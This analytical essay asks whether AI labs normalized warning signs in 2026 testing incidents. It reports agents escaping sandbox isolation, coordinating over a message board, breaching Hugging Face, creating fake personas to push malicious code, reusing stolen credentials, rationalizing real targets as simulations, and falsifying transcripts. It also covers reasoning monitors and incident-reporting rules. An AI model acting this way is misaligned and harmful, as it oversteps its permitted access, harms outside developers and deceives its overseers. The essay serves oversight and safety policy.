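Both the standard and the breach are clear. The advice on June 27 looks like acceptance, but OpenAI's account mentions no formal review that declared the behavior tolerable, whereas NASA's reviews did declare the O-ring problem tolerable. The restart on July 7 followed real repairs, so the people who approved it were not knowingly lowering the standard, but they lacked information. OpenAI admits that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. This is closer to another part of the Challenger story, in which senior managers apparently never learned that the O-rings were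 under a launch constraint.

Knowing the reasons for the on-call advice would help settle whether warning signs had become routine. Responders had become habituated if they thought agents always do this sort of thing, but had made an ordinary error of judgment if they thought the outer network controls would hold. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response.

The agents' behavior had also been getting worse without anyone tracking it. OpenAI later reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model involved and found that the model had increasingly probed its surroundings and sent unauthorized messages. Training had rewarded some of the probing. OpenAI already had monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before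 the breach of Hugging Face. This estimate may be somewhat generous, since OpenAI now knows what to look for.

The tests made trouble more likely. They included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these unsolved tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. At least some of them were impossible, and the agents rarely gave up.

### A permission that outlived its reasons

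AISI's incident began on July 25, four days after OpenAI revealed its part in the Hugging Face breach. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent submitted malicious code to an unrelated open-source project and created fake people to press for its approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

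Nobody at AISI had broken a rule. Its hacking tests normally allowed open internet access, because agents needed to download tools and AISI wanted to measure what a capable human attacker could do. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced." The incident doesn't fit the shuttle pattern exactly, because AISI had not relaxed a stricter standard. Its judgment may have been sound when it was made, like the decision to leave the PHP bugs unfixed.

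AISI used finer network controls in all its evaluations except hacking tests. After OpenAI's disclosure on July 21, someone could have questioned this exception. But four days is little time to redesign a testing program, and the two cases looked different because OpenAI's agents had escaped from isolation, while AISI's used a connection they had been given.

AISI contained the incident within an hour of the first alert, but by then the unsanctioned activity had gone on for up to three days. General security monitoring triggered the alert, not anything built to watch the test. AISI then paused its riskiest hacking tests. It tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests before resuming most evaluation work around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

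AISI and Anthropic both published further analyses on October 23. For AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulated copies, as reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar but less pronounced behavior in other companies' models.

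Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. Otherwise, because alarming behavior usually appears in tests first, a laboratory could explain away every instance by saying that the model knew it was only a test.

Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment," according to Constantin's *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (2026), although the company could also have blamed the test. The instructions mistakenly said that the intended route was off limits, which made an honest solution very hard or impossible. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

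### Misbehavior that Anthropic had seen before

In a separate assessment, Anthropic describes four cases in which its own Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left them connected.

The earliest case was in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't identify it until August. That incident is evidence of poor detection rather than normalization, because staff can't become used to a warning they haven't noticed. Anthropic has since searched about 481 million transcripts, reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no further cases as severe.

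Anthropic's system cards, which describe how its models behaved in tests, offer a better parallel with the O-rings. Anthropic blames the incidents on recklessness and on biased reasoning (interpreting the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on). It had reported milder forms of both in earlier cards. In a business simulation, Claude Fable 5 rationalized price-fixing after calling it unethical. Claude Mythos Preview searched for users' login details.

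Then Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository that programmers install code from. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Anthropic had already documented a milder form of the fault and kept building. It says that the behavior was more severe than anything in its system cards but not a new kind of misalignment. This could be a frank admission that the mild cases had been warnings, or it could reflect the kind of familiarity that reassured the shuttle engineers.

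Anthropic's next step counts against the gloomier reading. On July 30 it had described three of the incidents as closer to operational failures, mainly because the models had written in their reasoning that the internet was a simulation. It then replayed the Mythos 5 incident with stronger hints that the targets were real, and the model stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic withdrew its first explanation and called the behavior misaligned. This revision made the incidents sound more serious, the opposite of what NASA did when it reclassified foam strikes.

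Anthropic's pre-release audits had not shown how severe the problem was. The company has added tests for it, including a hacking task that the model cannot solve within the rules. In one of these tests, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

This is progress, but reviewers may be tempted to use the new rate as their baseline. If the next model does it 20% of the time, that will be a one-third improvement over the last model, but one run in five will still violate the original standard that models must not attack outsiders. Anthropic hasn't made this mistake, since it still calls the 30% rate concerning. It would be less likely to make it if it announced, before testing a model, what result would block the model's release.

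### Whether standards became stricter

Changing the rules after an incident is better evidence that an organization has stayed alert than publishing the incident. NASA documented its burned O-rings thoroughly but didn't stay alert to the danger.

| Organization | Rule before the incident | Changes afterward | Effect on training or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Test agents stay off the internet and apart from each other | Stronger isolation, wider monitoring of models' reasoning, clearer authority to stop and restart tests | Paused some training and put its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold |
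| AISI | Open internet access in hacking tests | Staff must justify internet access, and monitoring can block actions during a test | None, since AISI doesn't release models |
| Anthropic | No internet access in these tests | Hardened test systems, requirements for outside testing partners | Added pre-release tests for the behavior |

All of these changes make the rules stricter, the opposite of what normalization of deviance would predict. OpenAI's most useful change makes pausing the default. When its monitors raise the most severe kind of alert, responders have 30 minutes to establish that it is false, and if they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On June 27, the test would keep running unless someone made a case for stopping it, much as NASA made engineers prove that a launch was unsafe.

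The 30-minute check could still easily become a formality, as NASA's launch constraint on the O-rings did, if nearly all alerts turn out to be false. Mills (2026) reported in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents by late September. If severe alerts arrived ten times a day and one in 500 were real, responders would see a real one about every 50 days and spend the rest of their time confirming that nothing was wrong.

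Stricter release standards would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) makes the general point that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still developing their models. A laboratory could withhold every dangerous model from the public and still let its standards slip in training and testing.

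### Employees who are still alarmed

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported on November 24 that many employees at the two companies no longer believe their employers can safely release their most powerful internal models. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some think researchers can fix the problem, while others want companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would put profit ahead of safety, and several thought executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become.

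The two dozen anonymous sources may not be representative of their colleagues, because worried people have more reason to talk to a reporter. But these employees clearly haven't become used to the danger or concluded that nothing can be done about it. Their alarm doesn't guarantee safety, because managers can overrule engineers, as Thiokol's managers did before the Challenger launch.

Management has also responded to the concern. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and cited a delay in pretraining.

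If the most worried people keep leaving a laboratory, those who remain will be calmer on average, and the laboratory can look complacent even if nobody there changes their mind. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024, said publicly that safety had taken second place to products, and soon joined Anthropic. A researcher studying whether staff get used to warning signs would therefore have to follow the same people over time.

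No AI company seems to have published an independent survey of its safety culture. A good one would ask staff whether they had seen a model break a safety rule in the past year, whether they reported it, and what happened next. It would also ask whether they thought they could get a test stopped.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from retaliating against staff who report a catastrophic danger, if their job is to assess or manage the gravest risks. The largest developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for such reports. An engineer elsewhere in the company who notices something strange may have less protection.

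### How aviation and nuclear power handle warnings

In late 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later a TWA crew that hadn't received the warning made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Inside OpenAI, between late May and early July, a warning also failed to reach the people who needed it.

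Partly because of that crash, NASA has run a confidential system for reporting aviation near misses since 1976. Regulators generally waive penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. Flying has become much safer since then, but aircraft, instruments and training also improved, so nobody knows how much the reports contributed. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports doesn't show how often near misses happen.

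| Safeguard | Aviation and nuclear power | AI companies in 2026 | California and New York laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent investigation | A federal board with subpoena power investigates airline crashes | Outside researchers investigate by invitation | Not required |
| Near-miss reporting | Pilots can report confidentially, and nuclear plants must report many events that harm nobody | Companies mostly decide what to disclose | Developers must report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California, and within 72 hours in New York from January 2027 |
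| Authority to stop | Reactor operators can shut down a reactor themselves | OpenAI's responders can end a test | Not required |

The reporting rules may not cover the most informative near misses. Under California's definition, a critical safety incident usually involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, and the Hugging Face breach hurt nobody. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. This might qualify, but a company could reasonably argue that it doesn't.

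Companies have voluntarily disclosed a good deal. The Record described AISI's disclosure as the third major one of its kind in three weeks, and ITPro's *Six things OpenAI learned about AI from the Hugging Face incident* also mentions an admission from Meta. The weakness of a voluntary system is that a company can stop disclosing when doing so would harm it too much.

Outside investigators also depend on the lab's goodwill. METR sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, to OpenAI for a total of six days. They could study how the agents behaved between June 26 and July 13, but not the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. They therefore learned a lot about the agents but much less about the decisions of OpenAI's staff, where normalization would show up.

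OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It stands by its conclusions but admits that fear of discouraging companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and editing judgments. Air crash investigators don't have this worry, because an airline can't decline the next investigation.

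METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader. It runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets employees share confidential information. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, so it has less leverage than its official status suggests.

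A regulator with legal powers can still come to treat warning signs as routine. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Deposits from the leak had been visible for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had inspectors at the plant and had drafted an order to shut it down for inspection by the end of 2001, but agreed to let it run until mid-February.

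AI laws could better expose drift if they covered decisions as well as harm. A state could require laboratories to record every severe alert, whether staff stopped the activity, who decided, and why. An outside reviewer could then check whether staff were letting more alerts pass each month without learning anything new about the danger. The record for June 27 would have shown agents in separate tests communicating through a shared service, a decision to continue, and the reason for it.
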